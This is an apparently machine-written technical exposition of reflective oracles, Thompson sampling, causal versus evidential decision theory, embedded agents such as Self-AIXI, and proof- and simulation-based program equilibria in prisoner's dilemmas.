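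This standard doesn't count permanent losses. If a player falls into a trap where every reward is zero, the best value still possible is also zero, so its shortfall is zero from then on. A Thompson sampler may therefore meet the standard even after falling into a trap that a cautious Bayesian player would have avoided.

Thompson sampling must also belong to the reflective class, since the players' subjective environments would otherwise fall outside their hypotheses. A strategy in the class must determine the odds of the next move from the history alone, but a Thompson sampler also remembers which hypothesis it drew. Wyeth and colleagues therefore calculate how likely each hypothesis is to be the current one, given the weights at the last draw and the player's moves since then. Suppose two hypotheses had equal weight at the last draw, and the best strategy is always to play heads under one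 and always to play tails under the other. If the player has just played heads, it must have drawn the first hypothesis, so it will play heads again.

This calculation requires weights that a machine with the oracle can estimate and that add up to 1. Leike and colleagues also allowed simplicity weights with a smaller sum and described the shortfall as unimportant. But with such weights, a Thompson sampler might run forever trying to draw a hypothesis. The self-referential construction solves this problem for the dominating mixture, because only the mixture's overall forecasts matter. Thompson sampling, however, needs a separate weight for each hypothesis, and Wyeth and colleagues note that these might not add up to 1 if the oracle completed each one separately.

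### Convergence in unknown games

A strategy is an ε-best response at a given time if no other strategy would raise the player's expected payoff from then on by more than ε. Leike and colleagues stated a convergence theorem for unknown games, which Wyeth and colleagues prove again. Under this theorem, if all players' strategies belong to the reflective class and are asymptotically optimal in mean, then for every ε above 0, the probability that each player's strategy is an ε-best response converges to 1. Players are in an ε-Nash equilibrium when all their strategies are ε-best responses at the same time.

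The last step of the proof uses the fact that payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so the shortfall can't be negative. If its expected value is 0.001, the probability that it is 0.05 or more is at most 0.001/0.05, or 2%. This probability tends to zero as the expected shortfall does. If three players each have an expected shortfall of 0.001, the probability that they all give 0.05-best responses is at least 94%.

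If the oracle is limit-computable, so are the Thompson samplers' strategies. The same set of limit-computable strategies therefore converges in this sense in every computable game.

This result is weaker than the one for known repeated games, in which players eventually stay close to equilibrium play with probability 1. When the game is unknown, the probability of a poor response at any given time tends to zero, but poor responses may keep occurring, increasingly rarely. The equilibrium also need not be subgame-perfect. Leike and colleagues consider this unavoidable in an unknown game, because players generally don't learn what would happen after actions they never take and so may respond badly if those actions are taken.

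None of these theorems gives a rate of convergence. For known games, play eventually stays close to equilibrium, but the theorem gives no way to calculate the round after which it does. Against a deterministic opponent, dominance limits how many times the mixture can give the actual move a probability of 1/2 or less, but the last of these errors may come after any number of rounds. If a computer approximates the oracle, the oracle's answers also take an unknown time to settle, which adds to the delay.

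The theorems also don't determine which equilibrium the players reach. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), notes that two Thompson samplers in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma need not learn to cooperate, because constant defection is also a Nash equilibrium. The outcome depends on their initial beliefs and on chance. With the payoffs used earlier, players who settle on defection get 1 per round instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating.

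## What if an agent's own choice is evidence about the world?

The agents so far have followed causal decision theory, which ignores what an action indicates but doesn't cause. This makes no difference to an agent choosing between $20 and $15, but it can matter when the world contains a prediction of the agent or a second copy of it, because the agent's choice is then evidence about something it doesn't influence. Evidential decision theory takes this evidence into account. The agent calculates the expected utility conditional on having taken each action, then chooses the action with the highest.

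### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the standard example in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a clear box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1 million or nothing. It can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

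In the causal construction, let action 1 be taking both boxes and action 0 taking only the opaque box. Like Death in Damascus, the predictor runs the agent's program once. If the oracle answers 1 to the agent's query with probability q, the opaque box is full with probability 1 − q. The counterfactual program C replaces the agent's action but leaves the predictor's run unchanged, so taking both boxes always brings $1,000 more, whatever q is. On a utility scale from 0 for nothing to 1 for $1,001,000, this difference is about 0.001, so the comparison machine outputs 1 with probability about 0.5005 and the oracle must answer 1 every time.

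The predictor's run therefore also returns 1, the opaque box is empty, and the agent leaves with $1,000. Only one answer is consistent here, unlike in Damascus, where the better city depended on q and the oracle had to randomise. A program that always took just the opaque box would have left with $1 million.

### A prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy

In the second example, the agent plays a single prisoner's dilemma against another agent that runs the same program. Each gets 0.7 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect. If only one defects, that agent gets 1 and the other gets 0. Whatever its copy does, an agent that cooperates lowers its own payoff by 0.3 and raises its copy's by 0.7.

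Defecting is better by 0.3 whatever the copy does. If action 1 is defection, the comparison machine outputs 1 with probability (0.3 + 1)/2 = 0.65, so the oracle returns 1 and both agents defect. Each gets 0.3, although two cooperating copies would each get 0.7.

The modeller could change this result by supplying a different C. If C replaces the moves of both copies, it returns 0.7 for cooperation and 0.3 for defection. The comparison machine then outputs 1 with probability 0.3, and both agents cooperate. The same change made the traveller to Damascus die every time. This change resembles the theory that Soares and Levinstein propose as an alternative to causal decision theory. But the modeller still has to decide which parts of the world change with the agent's action. Evidential decision theory appears to make this choice unnecessary, since an agent can condition on its action using only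 the world program W.

### The case for each verdict

The causal argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is that the opaque box is already full or empty, and a friend who could see inside would advise taking both in either case. The evidential argument for taking only the opaque box is that, if the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent who does so expects $990,000, while one who takes both expects $11,000, so people who reason evidentially usually end up richer. Causal theorists reply that the predictor rewards a certain kind of agent, and that someone who finds the opaque box empty could not have got the million by leaving the $1,000 behind.

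*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, which reports an experiment on a language model, describes the same disagreement for an agent playing against a copy of itself. A player who cooperates gives up one point, and the copy gains two. A causal reasoner defects to keep the point, because its move has no effect on the copy's. An evidential reasoner cooperates because it takes its own cooperation as a sign that the copy will probably cooperate too, which would leave it one point ahead.

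Evidential theorists also have examples in which nobody predicts anything. *ECL potential objections and FAQ*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes one from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Let P be the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause you to take Bet 2 now. Bet 1 wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false. Bet 1 is better by $9 in both cases, so Ahmed argues that any causal theory must recommend it. Yet in a deterministic world, everyone who takes Bet 1 loses $1 and everyone who takes Bet 2 wins $1. A sceptical reply to the post argues that a causal theorist has no reason to take Bet 1, since taking Bet 2 makes P true. But P is about the past, which causal theorists normally hold fixed when they compare actions, and giving up that assumption gives up much of what separates causal from evidential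 theory.

Soares and Levinstein describe a case that counts against evidential decision theory. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1 million. A predictor who knows whether the rumour is true sends her a letter asking for $1,000, but only if either the house is sound and she will pay, or it has termites and she will refuse. Once she has the letter, paying would mean that the house is sound, so an evidential agent pays. But paying has no effect on whether the house has termites. If 1% of houses have them, agents who pay lose $1,000 in the other 99% of cases and suffer just as much termite damage as agents who refuse.

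### Conditioning on an action that never happens

An evidential agent with a reflective oracle needs the expected utility of each action, given that it takes that action. A machine R(a) can sample an outcome conditional on action a. It runs the whole world program, including the agent, and returns the outcome if the agent took action a. Otherwise, it runs the program again. We can then write the comparison machine as before, with R(1) and R(0) in place of C(1) and C(0).

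This works if the agent takes both actions with positive probability. But if the probability of an action is zero, R keeps running the world forever. The conditional expectation is undefined too, because it would require dividing by zero.

*EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* shows how much damage this can do in a simple problem, the choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The post suggests, without having checked, that an evidential agent with a reflective oracle might always take the $5. We can confirm this using the machine R. If the agent always takes the $5, the run that continues until it takes the $10 never ends, so the comparison machine has no output and the oracle may assign it any completion. If the oracle's cut-off is 0.2, it answers 0 at the threshold 1/2 and the agent takes the $5 every time, which is consistent with what we assumed. The oracle on which the agent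 always takes the $10 is also consistent.

No mixture of the two is consistent. If the agent took each bill with some positive probability, both runs would finish. With a utility of 0.01 per dollar, the comparison machine would output 1 with probability 0.525, so the oracle's answer would have to select the $10 every time. The bad solution therefore requires the probability of taking the $10 to be exactly zero.

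A causal agent avoids the problem because C returns an outcome for every action, including those the agent never takes. But as the post notes, if physical law determines that the agent takes the $10, then it takes the $5 only in a world where a law fails, and that failure might have other consequences. Another option is to make the agent explore by taking each action with some small probability. The conditional probabilities are then defined, but the agent sometimes deliberately takes the wrong bill.

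The post proposes a *conditional oracle*, which answers questions about which of two conditional probabilities is greater. It covers a finite set of machines that always halt. As with correlated oracles, all machines share one randomly chosen table of answers. If every possible table has some chance of being chosen, the agent takes each action with positive probability and all the questions have correct answers. But such a distribution is usually inconsistent, because it includes tables with wrong answers. The post therefore accepts a distribution only if it is a limit of distributions that give every table some chance. The correct answers about those distributions must also approach the original distribution, or several distributions of which it is an average. Kakutani's theorem again guarantees that a distribution meeting these conditions exists.

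With this oracle, the agent takes the $10. In every nearby distribution, it takes the $10 at least occasionally and gets a better outcome when it does. The correct answer there is therefore always to take the $10, and this also holds in the limit. The idea is close to trembling-hand perfection, which also tests a solution by adding small errors.

However, small errors can mislead an agent that makes several decisions. A comment under *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* gives an example with two agents in sequence. The first can end the game with a utility of 0 or pass control to the second, which chooses between utilities of 0.5 and 1. Suppose a nearby distribution assigns probability 0.01 to a table where the first agent ends the game and the second would choose 1, and probability 0.0001 to a table where the first passes and the second chooses 1. Otherwise, the first passes and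 the second chooses 0.5. Given that the second agent's answer is 1, the expected utility is only 0.0001/0.0101, or about 0.01, so the second agent chooses 0.5. If the two small probabilities shrink to zero in the same ratio, it still chooses 0.5 in the limit. The comment describes this as an irrational threat that has an effect even though its probability is zero.

Another comment points out that an agent cannot check whether an action has probability zero before conditioning on it. Diagonalisation rules this out, because an agent that could make this check could take action 1 exactly when the probability that it takes action 1 is zero, which is a contradiction.

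### Independent calls and shared tables

Suppose that the agent takes each action with positive probability, so that probabilities conditional on either action are defined. With an ordinary reflective oracle, the agent's action still gives it no evidence about what its copy does, because the two copies make separate calls to the oracle and separate calls are independent. If the program defects with probability q, the copy cooperates with probability 1 − q whether the agent cooperates or defects. Cooperation is therefore worth 0.7(1 − q) and defection 0.3 + 0.7(1 − q), so defection is better by 0.3, just as it was for the causal agent.

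The agents also learn nothing about each other in an ordinary Nash equilibrium, where they randomise separately. The *MIRIx Stanford report* uses this to show that every Nash equilibrium is also an equilibrium for evidential players.

An evidential agent that always cooperates with its copy is consistent with an ordinary oracle. Because the agent never defects, the expected utility of defecting is undefined, and the oracle may assign it a low value. This is the same mistake that makes an agent always take the $5 bill, and it has nothing to do with the copy. A cooperative oracle would select mutual cooperation over mutual defection, but the agent would still be cooperating because of a meaningless estimate. If the agent had any chance of defecting, however small, the estimate would be defined and the agent would defect.

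To make the agent's move informative, the oracle has to correlate the copies' answers. The *MIRIx Stanford report* tries this by starting from a joint distribution over both players' moves. Suppose both cooperate with probability 0.99 and both defect with probability 0.01. A player then expects a payoff of 0.7 given that it cooperates and 0.3 given that it defects. Cooperation still has the higher expected payoff as the probability of defection shrinks to zero, so mutual cooperation is an evidential equilibrium.

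Unfortunately, the distribution may contain any correlation, even between two players with nothing in common. A reader noticed that the workshop's definition seemed to reduce to a much simpler condition. The definition's author agreed that it was probably wrong and proposed another, which also turned out to be flawed.

With conditional oracles, the choices of exact copies are correlated because both copies submit the same query to the same table and so always receive the same answer. In every nearby distribution, an agent gets 0.7 if it cooperates, because its copy cooperates too, and 0.3 if it defects. By the same argument as for the $10 bill, both copies cooperate. Similarly, if the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs the agent's program with the same table, its prediction is always right, and the agent takes only the opaque box.

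Sharing a table doesn't guarantee cooperation. In *A correlated analogue of reflective oracles*, machines also share one table, but each agent compares its actions while holding the others' answers fixed, so two such agents defect in any prisoner's dilemma. The paper's setup also rules out queries that depend on their own answers, which excludes exact copies.

The result for conditional oracles also doesn't extend far beyond exact copies. If we add a do-nothing instruction to one of the programs, the two agents submit different queries. The table has separate entries for these queries, and the definition doesn't require them to agree. Both agents defect if the rare errors in the nearby distributions are independent, but both cooperate if the errors usually affect both entries together. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* lists games with several such agents among its open questions.

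### Agents that are unsure of their own strategy

Agents can be similar without having identical source code, and in practice an agent may have to judge from experience how similar another one is. Its own move can then be evidence about the other agent, as long as it is uncertain about its own strategy.

Suppose the agent thinks it and its copy follow the same strategy, but doesn't know which. It assigns probability 1/2 to a strategy of cooperating 90% of the time and 1/2 to a strategy of cooperating 10% of the time. The agent and its copy still randomise independently. If the agent cooperates, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the more cooperative strategy to 0.9, so the copy cooperates with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the agent defects, the copy cooperates with probability 0.18.

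| Agent's move | Probability that the copy cooperates | Expected payoff by the evidential rule | Expected payoff by the causal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.82 | 0.574 | 0.35 |
| Defect | 0.18 | 0.426 | 0.65 |

The causal rule uses a probability of 0.5 in both rows because a causal agent doesn't update on its own move before comparing the payoffs. With these payoffs, an evidential agent cooperates if its cooperation raises the copy's probability of cooperating by more than 3/7, or about 0.43.

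This reasoning depends on the agent not knowing the strategy. If it knew that the strategy was to cooperate 90% of the time, it would learn nothing new from its own move and would defect. A machine with a reflective oracle can find its own probability of cooperating by binary search, so a theory of evidential cooperation has to explain why the agent is uncertain about itself and what happens as it learns.

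### Self-AIXI

In 2023, Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that learns about itself, though for a different purpose. It avoids AIXI's long search through possible futures by predicting its own later actions instead of planning them. It has one mixture of hypotheses about the environment and another about its own strategy. To evaluate an action, it calculates the expected reward of taking that action now and then behaving as its self-model predicts. It takes the action with the highest expected reward.

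For example, suppose going left gives a reward of 0.3 and ends the game. Going right gives nothing at first, but lets the agent choose next between rewards of 1 and 0. Ignoring discounting, AIXI would value going right at 1. Self-AIXI values it at the probability its self-model assigns to taking the reward of 1. If that probability is 0.2, Self-AIXI goes left. But if the agent has often seen itself take the better of two rewards, its self-model may assign a probability of 0.95, and Self-AIXI goes right. Each action improves a little on the strategy the self-model predicts, and the self-model can learn to predict these improvements. Under further assumptions, Self-AIXI comes to behave like AIXI.

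One of these assumptions, a grain of truth about oneself, is that the self-model gives positive weight to the strategy the agent really follows. This is hard to satisfy because the strategy depends on the self-model, so adding the strategy to the hypotheses changes the self-model, which in turn changes the strategy. Catt and colleagues left open whether any large class of strategies would satisfy the assumption.

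Wyeth and colleagues answer the question with a reflective oracle. If both mixtures belong to the reflective class, so does Self-AIXI's strategy, for the same reason that reflective AIXI's does. The dominating mixture for that class therefore gives the strategy positive weight, and the agent's forecasts of its own behaviour converge to the truth. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* reached a similar result at about the same time.

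Self-AIXI would still defect against its copy. It updates its self-model only on its actions and its model of the environment only on what it observes. In the two-strategy example, it would assign probability 1/2 to each strategy, separately for itself and for its copy. Cooperating would then change its beliefs about itself but not about the copy, so defection is better by 0.3.

### Beliefs about whole universes

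*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls agents of this kind decoupled, because they treat their own strategy as separate from the world. It proposes *embedded* agents instead. An embedded agent's hypotheses are universes, each of which gives a probability for every action and observation in the agent's history. The agent updates the weights of the universes after each action and after each observation.

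The agent then has to choose an action, but its mixture of universes only forecasts its next action and doesn't directly describe what would happen if it took a different one. The paper considers two ways to work this out. Conditioning on an action, which leads to evidential decision theory, also updates the agent's beliefs about which universe it is in. Intervening on the action, which leads to causal decision theory, leaves those beliefs unchanged. The paper adopts conditioning, partly because it allows new forms of cooperation and partly because current machine-learning models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily support interventions.

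To avoid conditioning on impossible actions, the paper requires a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the agent's mixture must give every finite history a positive probability. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough. The agent then never regards an action as impossible, even one it will never take. Unlike exploration, this removes the undefined values without making the agent take wrong actions. But the expected utility of an action the agent never takes then depends entirely on the hypotheses that allow for it.

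If the universes are deterministic, each action rules out all the universes in which the agent does something else. The agent takes the action that leaves the best universes, weighted by their probability. The paper describes this as acting "as if their actions decide which universe they live in". A causal theorist would object that the agent was in one particular universe all along. On the paper's account, the universe is indeed fixed, but this doesn't conflict with the agent's way of choosing, because the universe also determines the agent's decision.

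An embedded agent behaves differently from a decoupled one only if its beliefs about itself and about the rest of the world are coupled. The paper measures this by comparing the weight w(λ) of a universe λ with the separate weights of its two parts, the agent's strategy π and the environment ν:

S = log ( w(λ) / (w(π) × w(ν)) )

In the example of the two strategies, the universe in which both copies usually cooperate has weight 1/2. Each of its parts also has weight 1/2, so the product of the parts' weights is 1/4. With logarithms to base 2, S is 1 bit. If S is 0 for every universe, an embedded agent makes the same choices as a decoupled one.

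Coupling can also help an agent predict. If λ is the true universe, the expected total error of a Bayesian mixture is at most −log w(λ) bits. In the example, this limit is 1 bit for the coupled beliefs and 2 bits for the separate ones. The paper notes that these are only upper limits, and that strongly coupled beliefs sometimes lead to exactly the same forecasts as separate ones. But it proves that coupled beliefs predict at least as well on average if the universes occur with the probabilities the agent assigns. Coupled beliefs do worse in universes where the agents are less alike than the agent expected.

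The paper's main argument is that coupling follows from a preference for simple hypotheses. Suppose an agent's program takes 1,000 bits to describe. A universe with an unrelated second agent of the same length needs about 2,000 bits for the two programs. If the second agent is a copy, reusing the first program might take only 20 more bits. Each bit halves a hypothesis's starting weight, so the universe with the copy starts with about 2⁹⁸⁰ times the weight of the other. The paper proves that a Solomonoff prior over universes always gives positive mutual information between the agent's strategy and its environment, so S is positive on average.

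This theorem supports the claim that a reasoner without special assumptions will treat its actions as some evidence about others. But a positive average may be tiny. In our prisoner's dilemma, the agent's cooperation has to raise the copy's probability of cooperating by more than 3/7, and the theorem doesn't guarantee an increase that large.

One could also question whether embedded agents are a new kind of agent. The paper concedes that a decoupled agent can imitate one exactly, if its only hypothesis is an environment that responds to each action according to the embedded agent's forecast conditional on that action. But the imitator would have no uncertainty about its environment. Under Thompson sampling, for instance, it would behave differently from the embedded agent because it would have only one hypothesis to sample.

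### The reflective universal inductor

An embedded agent's forecasts converge to the truth if its mixture dominates the true universe. This is harder to arrange than for an ordinary environment because the true universe contains the agent, so changing the agent's prior or its way of planning changes its behaviour and therefore the universe it has to learn. An ordinary Solomonoff mixture over actions and observations doesn't suffice. Wyeth and Hutter showed in 2025 that an agent planning with such a mixture falls outside the mixture's hypotheses and therefore fails to learn from some sequences.

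*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* solves this in two ways. It first extends the reflective-oracle approach to a class of universes that machines with the oracle can generate. This class contains all computable universes as well as those with embedded agents.

The paper then introduces an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*, and proves that it exists. A reflective oracle answers questions about individual machines, and one has to build a predictor from its answers, for example by the rejection sampling described earlier. With the inductor, the programs in the hypothesis class consult the predictor itself. The inductor's hypotheses therefore include a universe containing an agent that plans with the inductor's forecasts.

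Both approaches involve self-reference, but a reflective oracle has to be right about every machine that consults it, whereas the inductor has to be a universal predictor for the programs that consult it. The inductor may therefore forecast any one of them badly at first and learn from what it observes. Diagonalisation still limits what those programs can do. If they could always read the inductor's forecasts to within 0.01, one of them could act as the contrarian, and the inductor could not dominate it.

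### Cooperation as an equilibrium

With this grain of truth, embedded agents that play a repeated game come to predict both themselves and each other. The paper introduces two new equilibrium concepts to describe what they will then do. These concepts draw on the *dependency equilibria* that Wolfgang Spohn proposed in 2003 and on Kalai and Lehrer's work on players with subjective beliefs.

In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's strategy is a best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including how the other agents resemble it. These beliefs must be right about what actually happens, but they may be wrong about what would happen if the agent behaved differently. In an *embedded equilibrium*, all agents judge these alternatives by the same method, which reflects their true similarities. Agents in a Nash equilibrium also share a method, since they all assume that the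 other players' strategies would stay the same.

The paper proves that embedded agents with a grain of truth converge to playing approximate subjective embedded equilibria in repeated games and, under additional conditions, approximate embedded equilibria. If the agents don't know the game or see only part of what happens, they converge to a weaker, correlated form of subjective embedded equilibrium. Mutual cooperation between copies is therefore a possible outcome for rational learners, even in a single prisoner's dilemma, where Nash equilibrium rules it out. Mutual defection also remains possible, because an embedded agent with decoupled beliefs chooses like a decoupled one.

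A simplified example shows how strongly the agents' choices can depend on the prior. Suppose that two copies have cooperated for 100 rounds and care almost only about the current one. Each still considers three kinds of universe possible. In most of the remaining weight, both cooperate in round 101. In a small part both defect, and in another small part only the agent itself defects. If the universes in which both defect have three times the weight of those in which only the agent does, defecting has an expected payoff of 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.475. This is less than the 0.7 from cooperating, so both agents cooperate. If the ratio is reversed, defecting has an expected payoff of 0.825, and both agents defect.

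When the copies cooperate, they rule out both kinds of defection for that round, but they don't learn which kind was more likely. They face the same question in round 102, with whatever ratio the prior gives for that round. Their cooperation can therefore last forever based on a belief they never test. For exact copies that receive the same information and never randomise, this belief is true, since neither could defect without the other. A causal theorist can accept that and still hold that the right question is what would happen if this agent alone had moved differently. Copies that start with the opposite ratio do test their belief, because they both defect and each learns that it was wrong to expect the other to cooperate.

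## What remains when computing power is limited?

A reflective oracle takes one step to answer a query about a machine that runs for a billion years. An agent betting on whether the digit of pi in position 10¹⁰⁰ is a 7 can write a program that calculates the digit and outputs 1 if it is a 7, submit the program to the oracle, and bet correctly. Like the perfect reasoner of decision theory, the agent knows everything that its hypotheses imply. The theory described so far provides no guidance for reasoners with limited time, who often know the rules of a situation but can't work out the consequences before they have to act.

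### Oracles for machines that finish in time

One response, explored in *Resource limited reflective oracles*, is to keep the oracle but require it to be right only about machines that finish quickly. MIRI's *May 2018 Newsletter* (2018) listed the post among new research write-ups. Its author spent about two hours on the results, so they are a first attempt.

Suppose a query contains a machine and a number n, and the oracle has to be right if the machine finishes within a time proportional to n². This doesn't limit the length of the computations the oracle has to predict. On input n, a machine can run some long computation for n steps. If the computation hasn't finished, the machine queries the oracle about itself with input 2ⁿ and outputs the answer. Writing 2ⁿ in binary takes only about n steps, so every run stays within its own time limit. If the first run covers 10 steps of the computation,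 the second covers 1,024 and the third covers 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with 309 digits. The oracle would therefore have to be right about every computation that ever stops, which no program can do.

The post therefore keeps the time limit fixed along a chain of queries. For a limit C, the oracle must be right about every machine that consults it and stops within C steps, and it may answer all other queries arbitrarily. A machine needs time to write each symbol of a query, so machines within the limit can submit only finitely many different queries. The answers then correspond to an equilibrium of a finite game. A commenter notes that the existence proof isn't rigorous but expects that it can be completed.

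Such an oracle is computable, but computing it takes very large resources. Even with a limit of 100 steps, nobody could store the whole table, because there are more than 10³⁰ possible queries of up to 100 bits. The post gives no upper limit on how powerful these oracles are.

It does show that these oracles are powerful. By its first theorem, if a program can solve a problem with a certain amount of memory, a machine with the oracle can solve it in time proportional to that amount. This is a large gain, because a program with 100 bits of memory can run for up to 2¹⁰⁰ steps before it repeats a state. The proof splits the run among a chain of machines. Each machine except the last carries out a few steps, writes the resulting state into a query about the next machine, and outputs the oracle's answer. The last machine outputs the result without a query, so the oracle must be right about it,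 and therefore about the machine before it, and so on back to the first.

The second theorem covers problems whose solutions are quick to check. Suppose a machine picks a random 100-bit candidate and outputs 1 if it is a solution and 0 otherwise. If a solution exists, the machine outputs 1 with probability at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰. One query to the oracle at the threshold 2⁻¹⁰¹ therefore determines whether there is a solution, whereas an ordinary program that tried candidates at random might need 10³⁰ attempts.

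The post suggests that one could use these oracles to build a reflective version of AIXItl, Hutter's variant of AIXI with limits on the length and running time of programs, but it doesn't build one. The agents would still rely on an oracle that does far more computation than they do.

### The difficulty of finding an equilibrium

Finding the oracle's answers can be hard even for a single game. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that correct answers to the players' queries give a Nash equilibrium, so a fast way to find the answers would also find equilibria fast. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) cites proofs that finding one equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete.

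PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists, but nobody knows a quick general method for finding it. In the standard example, arrows join points into paths, with at most one arrow into each point and one out of it. We know where one path starts and have to find an end of some path. The path we know must end somewhere, but if each point has a 100-bit label, it may pass through 10³⁰ points first. Nash's theorem similarly guarantees that an equilibrium exists without showing where it is. "Complete" means that a quick method for finding equilibria would give a quick method for every problem in the class.

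Finding the best equilibrium is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as solving any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check. This is a problem for an oracle that is supposed to choose an equilibrium that is good as well as consistent. But both results are about the hardest games, and simpler ones such as Matching Pennies can be solved with a few lines of algebra.

### Programs that prove things about each other

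Agents without an oracle can still predict each other if they can read each other's code. The simplest program that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma does so only if its opponent's code is identical to its own, so it defects against a copy with one extra space. The proof-searching programs of Barasz and colleagues, which cooperate only if they can prove that their opponent will, don't have this weakness.

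Let P be the claim that two copies of such a program cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives their cooperation as follows:

1. If P has a proof, each copy finds it and cooperates, so P is true. The formal system can read this off the code, so it proves "if P is provable, then P".
2. Löb's theorem says that a system which proves "if P is provable, then P" also proves P.
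3. A proof of P therefore exists. Both copies find it and cooperate.

When the copies rely on proofs, Löb's theorem leaves only the cooperative outcome. If each copy instead cooperated exactly when a reflective oracle answered that the other would probably cooperate, the oracle could answer yes to both or no to both, since either pair of answers would confirm itself, as with the truth-teller.

A program with limited time has to stop searching at some point. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", considers only proofs of at most k symbols. Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell showed in 2022 that two DupocBots still cooperate if k is large enough, by a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. One might expect CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection, to be even more cooperative. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization,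 Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove otherwise. With the payoffs from the last section, where mutual cooperation gives 0.7 and mutual defection 0.3, their results for large k are:

| Payoff of | against always cooperate | against always defect | against DupocBot | against CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| DupocBot | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
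| CupodBot | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

The outcome of the game between DupocBot and CupodBot had been an open problem. The solution uses a formal system that treats its symbols for the two moves alike, so exchanging them in a proof gives another proof of the same length. The exchange turns DupocBot into CupodBot, and it turns the claim DupocBot tries to prove, that CupodBot cooperates, into the claim CupodBot tries to prove, that DupocBot defects. The two proof searches therefore succeed or fail together. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though DupocBot had proved that CupodBot would cooperate, which is impossible if the system proves only true claims. So both searches fail, DupocBot defects, and CupodBot cooperates. The same exchange turns the proof that two DupocBots cooperate into a proof that two CupodBots defect.

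A causal agent with a reflective oracle always defects, so it gets 0.3 against DupocBot, while a second DupocBot would get 0.7. The oracle agent's world program contains its opponent's code, so it has no less information than DupocBot. It defects because it holds its opponent's move fixed when comparing payoffs, whereas DupocBot doesn't compare payoffs. The argument for using DupocBot applies to the player who submits the program, and even a causal reasoner can accept it in that role, because submitting a program that defects would cause the other DupocBot to defect too. But as Conitzer and Oesterheld point out, this argument relies on rational designers and doesn't explain how the agent itself should reason or learn.

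The players must also be able to see the relevant part of each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues consider players who can always change their program's move without the other player noticing. They prove that the stable outcomes with definite programs are then exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game with definite moves, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma both players defect.

Full access to the code also does not make cooperation the only equilibrium. In a set of eight programs, the same authors found equilibria with full cooperation, equilibria with full defection, and one in which both players cooperate with probability 11/18. They also simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs become more common. Every population they tried with these eight programs ended in full cooperation, as did 97.5% of populations with a set of ten.

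### When a failed search is hard to prove

When proof length is limited, confirming that a search failed sometimes takes a longer proof than the search allows. This problem doesn't arise in the same form without the limit. Suppose a program searches for a proof that it will defect, and cooperates if it finds one. Such a proof would make its own claim false, so none exists, and the program defects. If the system could always confirm a failed search within the length limit, it could prove within that limit that the program defects, and the search would have found that proof.

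This can make it impossible to say how two simple programs will play. Suppose DupocBot meets a program that searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. The search fails, so the program cooperates. DupocBot should cooperate in return, but only if it can prove within its limit that the search fails, and nobody knows whether a short enough proof exists. If one does, both programs get 0.7; otherwise DupocBot defects and gets 1, and the other program gets nothing. Duclaux and colleagues show that finding such a proof within the limit would settle an open problem about how long a system's proofs of its own limited consistency must be. This problem doesn't arise with a reflective oracle, because both programs stop and the oracle's answers only have to be correct about what they do.

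The searches are also far too long to run. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, there are about 10¹³⁰ strings of 100 symbols. *Math for AI safety* (2026) therefore describes the cooperation theorem as a proof of concept. Duclaux and colleagues rely on proofs of what the programs would do, rather than on running them. They checked their results in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs, using about 159,000 lines of code written mostly by language models.

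### Programs that simulate each other

Simulating an opponent is much easier than searching through all short proofs, as long as the simulation ends. To make sure it does, Caspar Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot (2019) cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, such as 0.01. Otherwise, it runs its opponent's program and copies the move.

When two of these programs play each other, each run in the chain of simulations has a 1% chance of being the last, so the chain ends with probability 1, after 100 runs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one before it copies that move, and so on back to the start. Both players therefore cooperate every time.

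Against a program that always defects, the FairBot still cooperates 1% of the time, so the defector gets 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.3 = 0.307. More generally, if the opponent cooperates with probability y, the FairBot cooperates with probability 0.01 + 0.99y, and the opponent expects 0.307 + 0.393y. This is highest when y is 1, so the opponent does best by always cooperating, which gets it 0.7. It can't cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game, because it receives the same input in both. Cooperation remains the best reply as long as the chance of copying, 1 − ε, is above 3/7. An evidential agent needs the same increase in its copy's probability of cooperating before it will cooperate, but here the opponent's program causes the increase.

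Proof-based and simulation-based programs can also cooperate with each other. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) treats the FairBot's coin flips as a string of random bits and considers two cases. If the first few bits are all 0, the FairBot cooperates, and otherwise it copies its opponent. Suppose the opponent cooperates if it can prove that the FairBot always cooperates with it. Such a proof would make the opponent cooperate, and the FairBot would then cooperate in both cases, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists.

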